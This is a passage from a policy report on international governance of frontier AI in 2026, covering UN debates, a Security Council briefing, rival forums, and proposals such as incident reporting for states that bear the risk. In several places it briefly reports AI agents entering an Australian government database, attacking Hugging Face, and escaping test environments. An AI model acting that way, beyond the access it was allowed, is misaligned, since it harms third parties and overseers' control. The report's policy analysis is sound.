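Hugging Face could at least turn to American courts and investigators, because the developer was American too. Australia, however, faced a cross-border case. On 23 September, its prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

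The agent's access to an Australian statistics database was far from a catastrophe, but Australia had no authority over the agent's developer. Australia is a risk-bearing state, though a rich one. It was also party to six of the seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's 2024 count, including the Bletchley and Seoul texts on frontier AI. None of those texts binds a company, so joining them did not protect the database. A developing country with fewer security staff would probably have been no safer, and might never have learned of the intrusion unless the developer chose to report it.

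### AI in the general debate

The General Assembly held its annual debate in New York from 22 to 28 September. A few days before it opened, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. At the close, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, said that 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke had raised AI, compared with five four years earlier. More delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights, according to *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕* (Shang, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report.

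Many of the 128 speakers who mentioned AI must have represented developing countries. At most 62 speakers, counting the European Union and the Vatican, could have come from outside the G77, so at least 66 of the group's members, or about half, mentioned AI. In Geneva, by comparison, only 35 G77 members other than China made a national statement in the government plenary.

The count gives a passing reference the same weight as a proposal. But the UN's account of the debate, which the Center on International Cooperation quotes, mentions control and accountability as well as fair access. Rahman asked who designs the technology, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for any harm. Those questions are closer to the concerns of a state that bears the risks than most of what governments said in July.

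Access still mattered a great deal to developing countries, partly because of the forecast economic benefits. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions. It also reports a very different view of the dangers from the main host state, the United States, where President Donald Trump called concerns about AI risk a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy".

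### The Security Council briefing of 23 September

On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France convened it as president of the Council for the month, and the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the United Kingdom had convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States its second in December 2024, and South Korea planned another for September 2025.

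Bengio briefed the Council for the Scientific Panel, alongside the chief executives of three American companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The News International's *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks* (2026) had reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were also invited, but accounts of the meeting name only these four briefers, none of whom came from a developing country.

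Barrot wanted states to write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary said governments had to ensure that AI was safe and that AI companies were transparent. Russia thought each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, another Chinese-language Xinhua report).

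Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, and warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the UN a year earlier, he had rejected global governance of AI, and the summer's incidents had evidently not changed the American position.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite position. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him warning against "digital hegemony" and calling AI "a shared asset for all humanity". China also asked for more open-source cooperation and for technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight. The last request could cover Chinese developers, but it doesn't specify which public authority would oversee them. China already regulates its own companies, so it could support the principle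 without accepting foreign inspections.

Two developing countries other than China stand out in press accounts of the meeting. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and objected to their receiving standards and norms they had not adequately helped to write. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued that the Council could not wait for a total collapse before organising collective defences, and that technology affecting war, sovereignty and stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council". He also warned against regulating AI too much or too little.

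These statements went further than most in Geneva. Kayikwamba Wagner asked for a role in making the rules, whereas most G77 members had asked for technology, money or skills in the July plenary. Brown wanted the one UN body with binding powers to treat AI as part of its remit. Neither is on record as proposing a specific limit on frontier developers.

In 2026 seven of the Council's 15 members are G77 countries other than China: Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. A decision needs nine votes and the other eight members are one short, so the seven could together block a text on AI that ignored them. To pass one of their own, they would need two more votes and no veto from any permanent member, and an American veto seems plausible given the American speech.

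They have more freedom over the agenda, because the presidency rotates every month in English alphabetical order and whoever holds it can organise a meeting like the French one. Liberia holds it in December 2026.

### What the four briefers wanted

All four briefers wanted governments or companies to share information about AI incidents, though they disagreed about much else. The table summarises their proposals as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

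| Speaker | On incidents | On other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism | International agreements that promote AI designed to be safe |
| Altman | Fast, accurate reporting and secure channels for sharing threats | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks |
| Amodei | Notification of incidents that matter to global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; common tests; ways for states to verify commitments |
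| Delangue | Global disclosure standards and mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did | More open-source tools, to spread capabilities and control |

Governments had left incident sharing out of both the Compact and resolution 79/325. The idea came back because companies had incidents to report and two of the largest developers now supported it. Developing countries did little to revive it, though they stand to benefit.

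How much developing countries benefit depends on who receives the reports. Altman's proposed secure channels would connect governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts, but they could easily start with a handful of trusted governments and never expand. States that bear the risk need prompt notice. Australia heard about the intrusion into its database only months after it happened, according to a headline in The News International. A rule requiring developers to promptly tell any government whose systems their agents enter would help even a country with no AI specialists, because ordinary security staff could then look for the damage.

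Amodei's verification proposal would be harder for governments to carry out, because they would have to assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their promises. Few developing countries could do this alone, so most would need a regional testing body or a trusted partner.

Safety proposals from the companies they would govern warrant caution, because large developers can afford compliance better than small ones and have an interest in helping to write the tests. Bengio acknowledged that many people regard the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, but replied that independent experts had validated the evidence on the agents' behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them in a race, saying that they could slow down if they wanted to, and called for frontier AI to be licensed.

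Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He wanted governments accountable to their people to shape those decisions. The government with direct legal authority over OpenAI is the American one, which the people of Kinshasa or Monrovia do not elect. International rules would be one way to give them a say, but Kratsios had just ruled those out.

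### Forums outside the two UN bodies

China's new organisation has attracted the most developing countries. In July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Most of the signatories are low- or middle-income countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). If so, at least 15 developing countries signed. Even if all 29 were G77 members, they would be little more than a fifth of the group.

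WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai and is open to every country. Its stated aim is to help countries of the global South develop, apply and govern AI. Its principles include equality, respect for sovereignty and joint consultation, but Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* describes no power to test models or set limits on developers. Members may well obtain training and technology on good terms, but they would have to persuade China in order to influence a Chinese developer through WAICO.

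The same statement, issued for the conference's chair, is firmer about frontier AI than the Geneva summary. It calls on leading AI companies to develop their models prudently, build in the necessary guardrails and guard against systemic risks. It also calls for clear limits on the authority of AI agents and for AI to remain under human control. Because it is a chair's text, it does not commit any government, but a WAICO member could quote it to Beijing if a Chinese model caused harm.

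Brookings sees WAICO as part of an alternative institutional structure for AI governance, but the chair's statement supports the UN Panel and the Dialogue. WAICO could still draw attention away from the UN without opposing it. A ministry with two officials who follow AI has to choose which meetings they prepare for, and a forum that offers equipment or training will often seem a better use of their time.

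The United States has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. After a second summit in June 2026 it had 24 signatories. Five of the ten newcomers were G77 members: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. El Salvador joined less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries issued a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

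The United States objects to global governance but evidently not to coalitions that it leads, such as Pax Silica. Pax Silica's founding declaration is non-binding and covers trade and supply rather than safety, but the coalition's practical offers are more specific than most made at the UN. The State Department plans a system to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports.

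The two host states have also dealt with each other directly. The Center on International Cooperation describes a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" as one of the main developments around the Assembly's high-level week. A working channel between the two governments could benefit everyone, since a misunderstanding about an AI-driven cyberattack could be dangerous. No other developing country is a party to the deal, so a third state whose hospitals or banks are affected by an incident has no right to be told what the two governments learn unless they agree to share it.

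The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). At most four of the six can be developing countries, since France and Canada are not. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

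Frontier developers have nevertheless signed the Paris Call, whereas governments chose not to seek their signatures in resolution 79/325. A government outside the Paris Call can still hold OpenAI to its public promise, but it had no say in that promise and can't assume that it will receive the alerts.

| Forum | Governments | Developing countries, excluding China | What members can do there |
|---|---|---|---|
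| US–China understanding | 2 | 0 | Deal with AI incidents between themselves |
| Paris Call | 6 | At most 4 | Share alerts and support outside testing, without common limits |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, including the EU | At least 5 | Cooperate on supply chains under a non-binding declaration |
| WAICO | 29 | At least 15, if Mills is right | Cooperate on developing, using and governing AI |
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 | 132 | Seek common understandings on priority areas in 2027 |

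Developing countries are most numerous in forums on access to technology. They have between zero and four places in the two arrangements that deal most directly with incidents. The UN Dialogue is an exception, since all of them can attend and its mandate covers safe AI, but its members have not yet discussed incidents there in any detail.

In July the ITU launched another new body, the AI for Good Global Commission, which brings developing-country leaders together with frontier AI developers. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state or government from Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda and Togo, as well as senior figures from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The commission's first priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, but it could also give these leaders a chance to ask Anthropic about its agents.

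### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The next day, he told a Security Council meeting on AI and drones in war that "killer robots must have no place in our future" (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). The Council can consider such weapons, which lie outside the Dialogue's civilian mandate.

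A year is very little time to agree on independent oversight of frontier developers. In 2025 governments needed eight months just to agree on the rules for the Panel and the Dialogue. Oversight would be far more contentious, and the United States had declared its opposition in the Council two months before. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for it.

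Developing countries could give the proposal a majority in the General Assembly, but not the consent of the states that host the developers. The G77 also may not make it a priority, as its July statement did not mention independent oversight. A framework that combined incident reporting with money for national testing teams might be more likely to win the group's support, since it would offer something to governments that worry about both risk and access.

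### From the 2027 Dialogue to the review of the Compact

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the United Nations, the Assembly's president appointed the Dialogue's co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, on 16 October. Saint Kitts and Nevis is one of the roughly 87 states that were party to none of the nine AI texts counted earlier, and no Caribbean state spoke in the government plenary in Geneva. South Korea hosted the 2024 AI summit and has its own AI developers.

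The co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors had in Geneva because they must also consult governments on common understandings. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that they use the Scientific Panel's work to guide the consultations. That could help get frontier risk onto the list, because the Panel has already published a brief on AI agents and its next annual report will inform the Dialogue. But a co-chair must be acceptable to all sides, so Williams cannot simply press for whatever the G77 wants.

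Holding the Dialogue in New York should make it easier for small states to take part, since most already have a mission there. It will also run back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for development, so some officials could attend both on one trip, though the saving is modest. The consultations beforehand matter more than the two days in May, and diplomats based in New York can follow them without travelling.

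The written submissions before Geneva suggest how those consultations may go. According to Brookings, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Companies and civil society can contribute to the consultations, but governments alone will agree the common understandings. If governments' priorities have not changed since the spring, frontier AI could drop off the list again. The summer's incidents and the September speeches suggest that some priorities have changed, though giving a speech in the general debate is much easier for a government than conceding a point in a negotiation.

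Whatever governments agree will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. The Center on International Cooperation dates the review to September 2027, while Brookings had placed it in May, alongside the Dialogue. September fits the resolution better, which assigns the review to the Assembly session that opens that month. A September review would also give governments four months after the Dialogue to turn a list of priorities into a firmer agreement.

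The review may also settle whether there will be a third Dialogue. Participants in a July discussion that Brookings helped to organise understood the mandate to cover only one more meeting, although resolution 79/325 calls for an annual event and sets no end date. Governments that want the Dialogue to continue after May 2027 would be wise to have the Assembly confirm that the mandate extends beyond then.

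## Whether risk-bearing states can change what frontier developers do

Frontier developers changed some of their practices while governments were setting up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Anthropic postponed a training run, six technology companies signed a safety accord at the White House, and the European Union (EU) gained the power to fine developers. Apart from EU members, the states that bear the risks of frontier AI had no visible part in these decisions. They can apply pressure in other ways, inside and outside the UN, but most of these depend on help from a host state or a large market.

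### Five decisions and who made them

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers come from the AI Act of 2024, which cites UN conventions on the rights of children and of people with disabilities in its preamble but predates the Compact. Most of the EU's 27 members have no frontier developer, so the Act is a case of risk-bearing states imposing duties on foreign companies, though none of the 27 belongs to the G77. In December, Reuters relayed a report that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had left their test environments.

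In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), said he had become convinced of the need to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. A democratic risk-bearing state might have a place in that plan, but he gave such states no specific role.

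President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under the accord, developers should monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and report to a board committee, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They should also ensure that their models do not hack into other systems, which would protect an Australian database as well as an American one. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre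 expansion* (2026).

Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January for its next model. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company said that it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved over 100 staff to safety work. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, so its main value may be as an example to competitors.

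The fifth decision is still pending. Three major proposals before the US Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable when their models act against third parties in ways nobody intended. That could help victims abroad if the final text covers them. Legislation had stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

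| Decision | Who decided | Part played by risk-bearing states |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers | EU institutions and member governments | Most EU members are risk-bearing, but none is in the G77 |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic | None on record |
| White House Accord | The US president and six companies | None on record |
| Training delay | Anthropic | None on record |
| Bills in Congress | Members of Congress | None on record |

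The most abrupt intervention of the year, the June order that made Anthropic shut down two models, came from the US government alone. The United States and China, the two main host states, also set up an incident hotline. Amodei welcomed the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where his plan for international coordination concerned the same two countries. Within days of the Chinese leader's state visit, however, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

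Neither Anthropic nor the White House is reported to have cited a UN text on AI or a request from a risk-bearing state among its reasons. The UN may still have had some effect, since Trump and the companies signed the accord six days after the Security Council discussed AI, and two of those companies had briefed the Council. But the American firms had already disclosed the incidents that the accord addresses, and those incidents would have caused alarm without any UN meeting.

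### How the UN could still matter

Supporters of the Panel and the Dialogue can point to three slower effects, the most immediate of which is shared evidence. A parliament deciding whether to connect AI agents to a hospital network can consult the Panel's September brief instead of relying on a vendor. A small country's negotiator can cite the brief rather than having to prove from scratch that the risk exists.

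Norms can also become law. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* suggests that the Dialogue could connect non-binding principles with binding instruments such as the Council of Europe's AI convention. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) argues that fields such as climate change, migration and health advanced only when governments combined scattered initiatives into one framework. Migration is a weak example, because the 2018 UN migration compact is non-binding and the United States stayed out of it.

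There is no clear case yet of risk-bearing states changing what frontier AI developers do. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by the United States, that encouraged governments to promote testing before deployment. The accord of September 2026 promises audits, but no public evidence connects it to the resolution, which a different American administration sponsored.

Finally, no one can shut risk-bearing states out of the UN. Summit hosts choose whom to invite, and developers choose whom to warn about an incident, but Ethiopia can raise frontier AI in the General Assembly at any time. Even the heads of major AI firms pleaded with the UN in September to set controls on their technology, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

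### Driftnets and nuclear weapons

A non-binding Assembly resolution can change what powerful industries do, as a dispute over driftnet fishing shows. In the 1980s, fleets from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fished the Pacific with driftnets up to 50 kilometres long, which also killed dolphins and seabirds. Pacific island states feared for their tuna but had no authority over foreign ships on the high seas. Their leaders called for a ban in July 1989. The Assembly recommended a moratorium that December, and in 1991 it set a deadline of the end of 1992. Japan resisted at first but agreed to stop, and large-scale driftnet fishing became rare and mostly illegal.

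The islands succeeded partly because the United States also opposed driftnets. It did so in part because the nets caught salmon from American rivers, and it threatened trade sanctions against countries whose fleets kept using them. Stopping also cost the fleets fairly little, since they could fish with other gear. The resolutions set the same rule and deadline for everyone, and the threat of losing American sales gave the fleets a reason to comply.

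The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had no comparable help. The Assembly voted in 2016 to open negotiations, and 122 states adopted the treaty the next year. It entered into force in 2021 and has more than 70 parties, mostly developing countries. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it or given up a weapon because of it. The treaty has probably strengthened the stigma against nuclear weapons, and some investors have dropped companies that make them, but it binds only the states that join.

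A treaty banning the most capable AI models would probably resemble the nuclear case, because the United States would stay out. A duty to report incidents is closer to the driftnet case, because it is narrow, costs developers little and doesn't require them to change their products. It would still need the backing of a large economy, and the most obvious candidate is the EU, which can already fine developers.

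### The case against relying on the UN

Critics first object that the UN lacks power over developers. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that researchers and civil society have already documented many of AI's harms, but that action is missing. They also fault the Dialogue and the Panel for rarely identifying who is responsible, whether frontier developers or governments that promote AI despite its harms.

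American opposition makes this weakness worse. At the General Assembly in September, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). China does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But China risks little by taking this position while the United States is certain to refuse, so its position does not reliably show what it would accept in a real negotiation.

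Even sympathetic observers expect weak texts. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) acknowledges that the inclusivity that gives the Dialogue legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder. Protecting children was one theme that stood out in the co-chairs' summary, and few governments would want to be seen disagreeing about it.

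Developing countries also disagree among themselves, and the G77 split slightly in the February vote on the Panel's members. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for the regulation of AI and Big Tech in his September speech, whereas Indonesia had argued in July that capacity should come before compliance. Chatham House says many countries in the global South put access ahead of regulation because they depend on the United States or China for technology.

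Governments may also fail to represent the people most at risk. Aneja and Gupta point out that power is unequal within countries too, and that the Dialogue largely left out AI in domestic surveillance. A government that monitors its critics with imported software has little reason to ask for limits on it. This is a good reason to hear from civil society as well, but not to leave governments out, since only they can pass laws or make claims against another state.

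The G77's own priorities are a bigger obstacle than lack of power, which is the most common objection but applies to every forum that a host state has not agreed to obey. As long as developing countries mostly ask for computing power and training, the United States does not have to respond on safety at all. If they jointly asked to be notified of AI incidents, it would have to refuse a specific and modest request.

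### The American argument and the replies

The United States objects to UN rules on principle. When the Assembly voted on the Panel, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate," according to AP. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that countries should develop their own rules and their own capacity to understand and use AI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish-language report *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. On this view, national institutions answer to voters and can correct their mistakes, whereas a global regulator might spread one bad rule everywhere.

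The other half of the argument is about innovation. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and said governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". He contrasted "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, with attempts to build every part of the AI supply chain at home, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). This is a real offer for developing countries, because partnership with American companies could bring them useful technology long before the UN reaches any agreement.

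Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, without sharing the administration's hostility to regulation. They consider a central AI authority premature and prefer a network of overlapping institutions with no single body in charge, as on the internet, because small coalitions can act faster and other efforts can continue if one fails. They also expect deep cooperation between the United States and China at the UN to remain limited.

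Australia's own rules did not stop an OpenAI agent from entering an Australian government database, which shows a weakness in the argument from sovereignty. A state that wants to control what happens on its own systems needs something from the developer's government, such as prompt notice or a legal remedy, and neither would let the UN dictate to the United States.

The objection that regulation hinders innovation is stronger against some proposals than others. A limit on how fast companies may improve their models would slow development, and a badly designed licence could protect large firms from competitors. But telling a foreign government that an AI agent has entered its network would not delay a useful product.

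The network model convincingly describes how AI governance works now, and the two UN bodies could be part of such a network. But networks tend to form around those who already have expertise and money. Kerry and colleagues recognise this when they call for low- and middle-income countries to have better access to the bodies that set AI standards. Even a network that acts quickly can leave governments outside all its coalitions uninformed.

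### Courts, markets and shared testing

#### An advisory opinion

Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on any legal question. Vanuatu, a Pacific state of about 330,000 people, led a campaign for such a request on climate change. The Assembly adopted the request by consensus in March 2023, with 132 co-sponsors. In July 2025, the Court found that states must take due care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies.

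A small state could try the same with AI, for example by asking what a government must do to stop systems developed on its territory from harming other countries. It would need good lawyers, a precise question and a majority, but not consensus. The Assembly's 1994 request on nuclear weapons passed by 78 votes to 43. The main drawback is how long the process takes. The climate opinion came almost 28 months after the request, and several generations of AI models could appear in that time.

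Advisory opinions are not binding, so an opinion alone would probably not lead host states to change their laws. The United States completed its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2026 despite the climate opinion. In December 2025, it opposed a resolution following up another opinion, on Israel's obligations. It said it would be "a gross infringement on sovereignty" for the Assembly to compel any nation to work with an organisation, according to Human Rights Voices' *Explanation of Position Before the Vote on a UN General Assembly Resolution* (2025). An opinion would be more useful to national courts and legislators, who could cite it.

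#### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

The legal principle behind such an opinion already exists. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that had damaged land in Washington State. It found that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another. In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China, Brazil and Kenya, agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for unlawful cyber operations. The Assembly then called on all states to follow the experts' report.

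A state harmed by a frontier model would find it difficult to prove its case. It would need to show where the harm came from, that the harm was serious, and that the host government had failed to take reasonable care. The developer would hold most of the evidence. Lawyers also disagree about whether entering a computer system without damaging it is serious enough to breach the duty.

The Panel could help with one part of the case, foreseeability. Once a UN scientific body has published a brief about escaping agents, a government cannot easily claim that they were unforeseeable.

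Canada had agreed to the arbitration, but the United States and China do not accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so a small state usually could not sue either country there unless that country consented. Both would be more likely to pay compensation quietly, without admitting fault, than to accept a ruling.

#### Conditions on market access

A government can bar a company from selling a model until it meets certain conditions. This works for the EU because developers want to sell to its customers. Chatham House notes that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but also finds that other countries have not generally copied the EU's rules.

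A small state has much less to offer. If a developer withdrew its model rather than accept Malawi's conditions, it would lose very little revenue, but Malawi's hospitals and businesses could no longer use the model. Even Africa as a whole has a smaller economy than France. Regional blocs could bargain better, and countries such as India, Indonesia and Brazil have enough users to matter on their own. A smaller government could start with public purchasing, for instance by buying only systems that have passed safety tests in the country's main languages.

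Developers are likely to comply with a country's rules where the revenue justifies the cost, but the developers' home governments may retaliate. Chatham House sees fear of an American backlash as one reason the EU has retreated from safety regulation. A market ban also doesn't keep out an AI agent that enters a country's systems over the internet.

#### Shared model evaluation

Countries that cannot afford a testing institute could share one. The British government initially gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years. The same budget split among Africa's 54 states would cost each about £0.9 million a year, and a tenth of that budget would cost each less than £100,000 a year. An institute that small could not match the British one, but it could check whether safeguards work in Hausa, Swahili or Amharic, which few others are likely to do.

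Such a body could test open-weight models and publicly available services without permission, but it would need the developer's cooperation to examine a model before release. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and the White House Accord promises outside audits, so American companies already accept some scrutiny. They would probably share findings and grant limited access before they shared weights. China's objection to outside access would be harder to overcome.

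Host states have the least reason to oppose shared evaluation. Countries could begin by evaluating models already on sale and publishing the results, which would give other buyers a reason to ask questions too.

### Proposals for the 2027 review

Governments can add to the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue when they review the Global Digital Compact. Researchers and officials have suggested changes that would close different gaps.

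| Proposal | Gap it would close | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports to affected states | Victims learn of an intrusion too late | How developers act before an incident |
| A right to question developers | Companies do not have to explain themselves to foreign governments | Whether their answers are complete |
| A common evaluation framework | Governments cannot compare safety tests | Access to unreleased models |
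| Studies commissioned by the Panel | Nobody tests models for neglected languages and settings | Whether developers act on the results |
| Regular regional meetings | Small states have little say in the agenda | Whether host states agree |
| Mandatory disclosure and red lines | Developers set their own limits | Who would enforce the rules |

Incident reporting has the best prospects. Guterres said at the General Assembly that the countries leading in AI must share information on emerging safety risks, and several developers support some form of reporting. Nuclear accident reporting is also a good precedent. The Soviet Union did not promptly tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires governments to notify countries that a nuclear accident may affect. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined.

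That history fits Chatham House's view that a durable system of AI governance may emerge only after a crisis. Risk-bearing states could draft the text before then, and would have to specify who reports, how quickly, and to whom. Telling all 193 member states about a security flaw before it was fixed would help criminals and hostile governments. A workable rule could require immediate notice to the affected state and a summary for everyone else after the fix.

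The Assembly could easily create a weak right to question developers by inviting each frontier developer to answer written questions from governments at the annual Dialogue, and publishing both the answers and any refusals. It could not make companies attend. Governments question each other in a similar process at the UN Human Rights Council, and the United States did not attend its scheduled review in November 2025. Companies with customers around the world might find it more embarrassing to stay away. Camelli and de Mooij warn that without a mechanism to hold companies accountable to all member states, small states could end up negotiating with firms whose technical advantages give them political influence.

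Camelli and de Mooij also propose a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework, which the Panel and national regulators would help to develop. It would set common risk categories, testing methods, and thresholds above which a developer should disclose information. Governments could then compare companies' claims. The framework would be most useful to countries that have their own testing body or share one, so it should be paired with the capacity funding that the G77 already wants.

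Letting the Panel commission studies would revive a G77 request that failed in 2025. Aneja and Gupta propose regular regional meetings with a mandate to shape the Dialogue's priorities, which could help countries that send one or two delegates. Both proposals would need money more than the host states' permission.

They go furthest in asking for mandatory disclosures, accountability requirements and enforceable red lines for frontier developers. This would address the largest gap, since no UN text stops a company from building a model it cannot control. But the states where developers are based would have to make such limits law, though the EU could impose some of them on companies that sell in its market.

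Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic AI risk, propose an even more ambitious plan. An international agreement would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research, with verification because the parties would not trust each other. A coalition led by the United States and China would run it. Risk-bearing states would benefit from the restraint without leading the negotiations, so they would have reason to ask for access to the verification results and a say in when the limits end.
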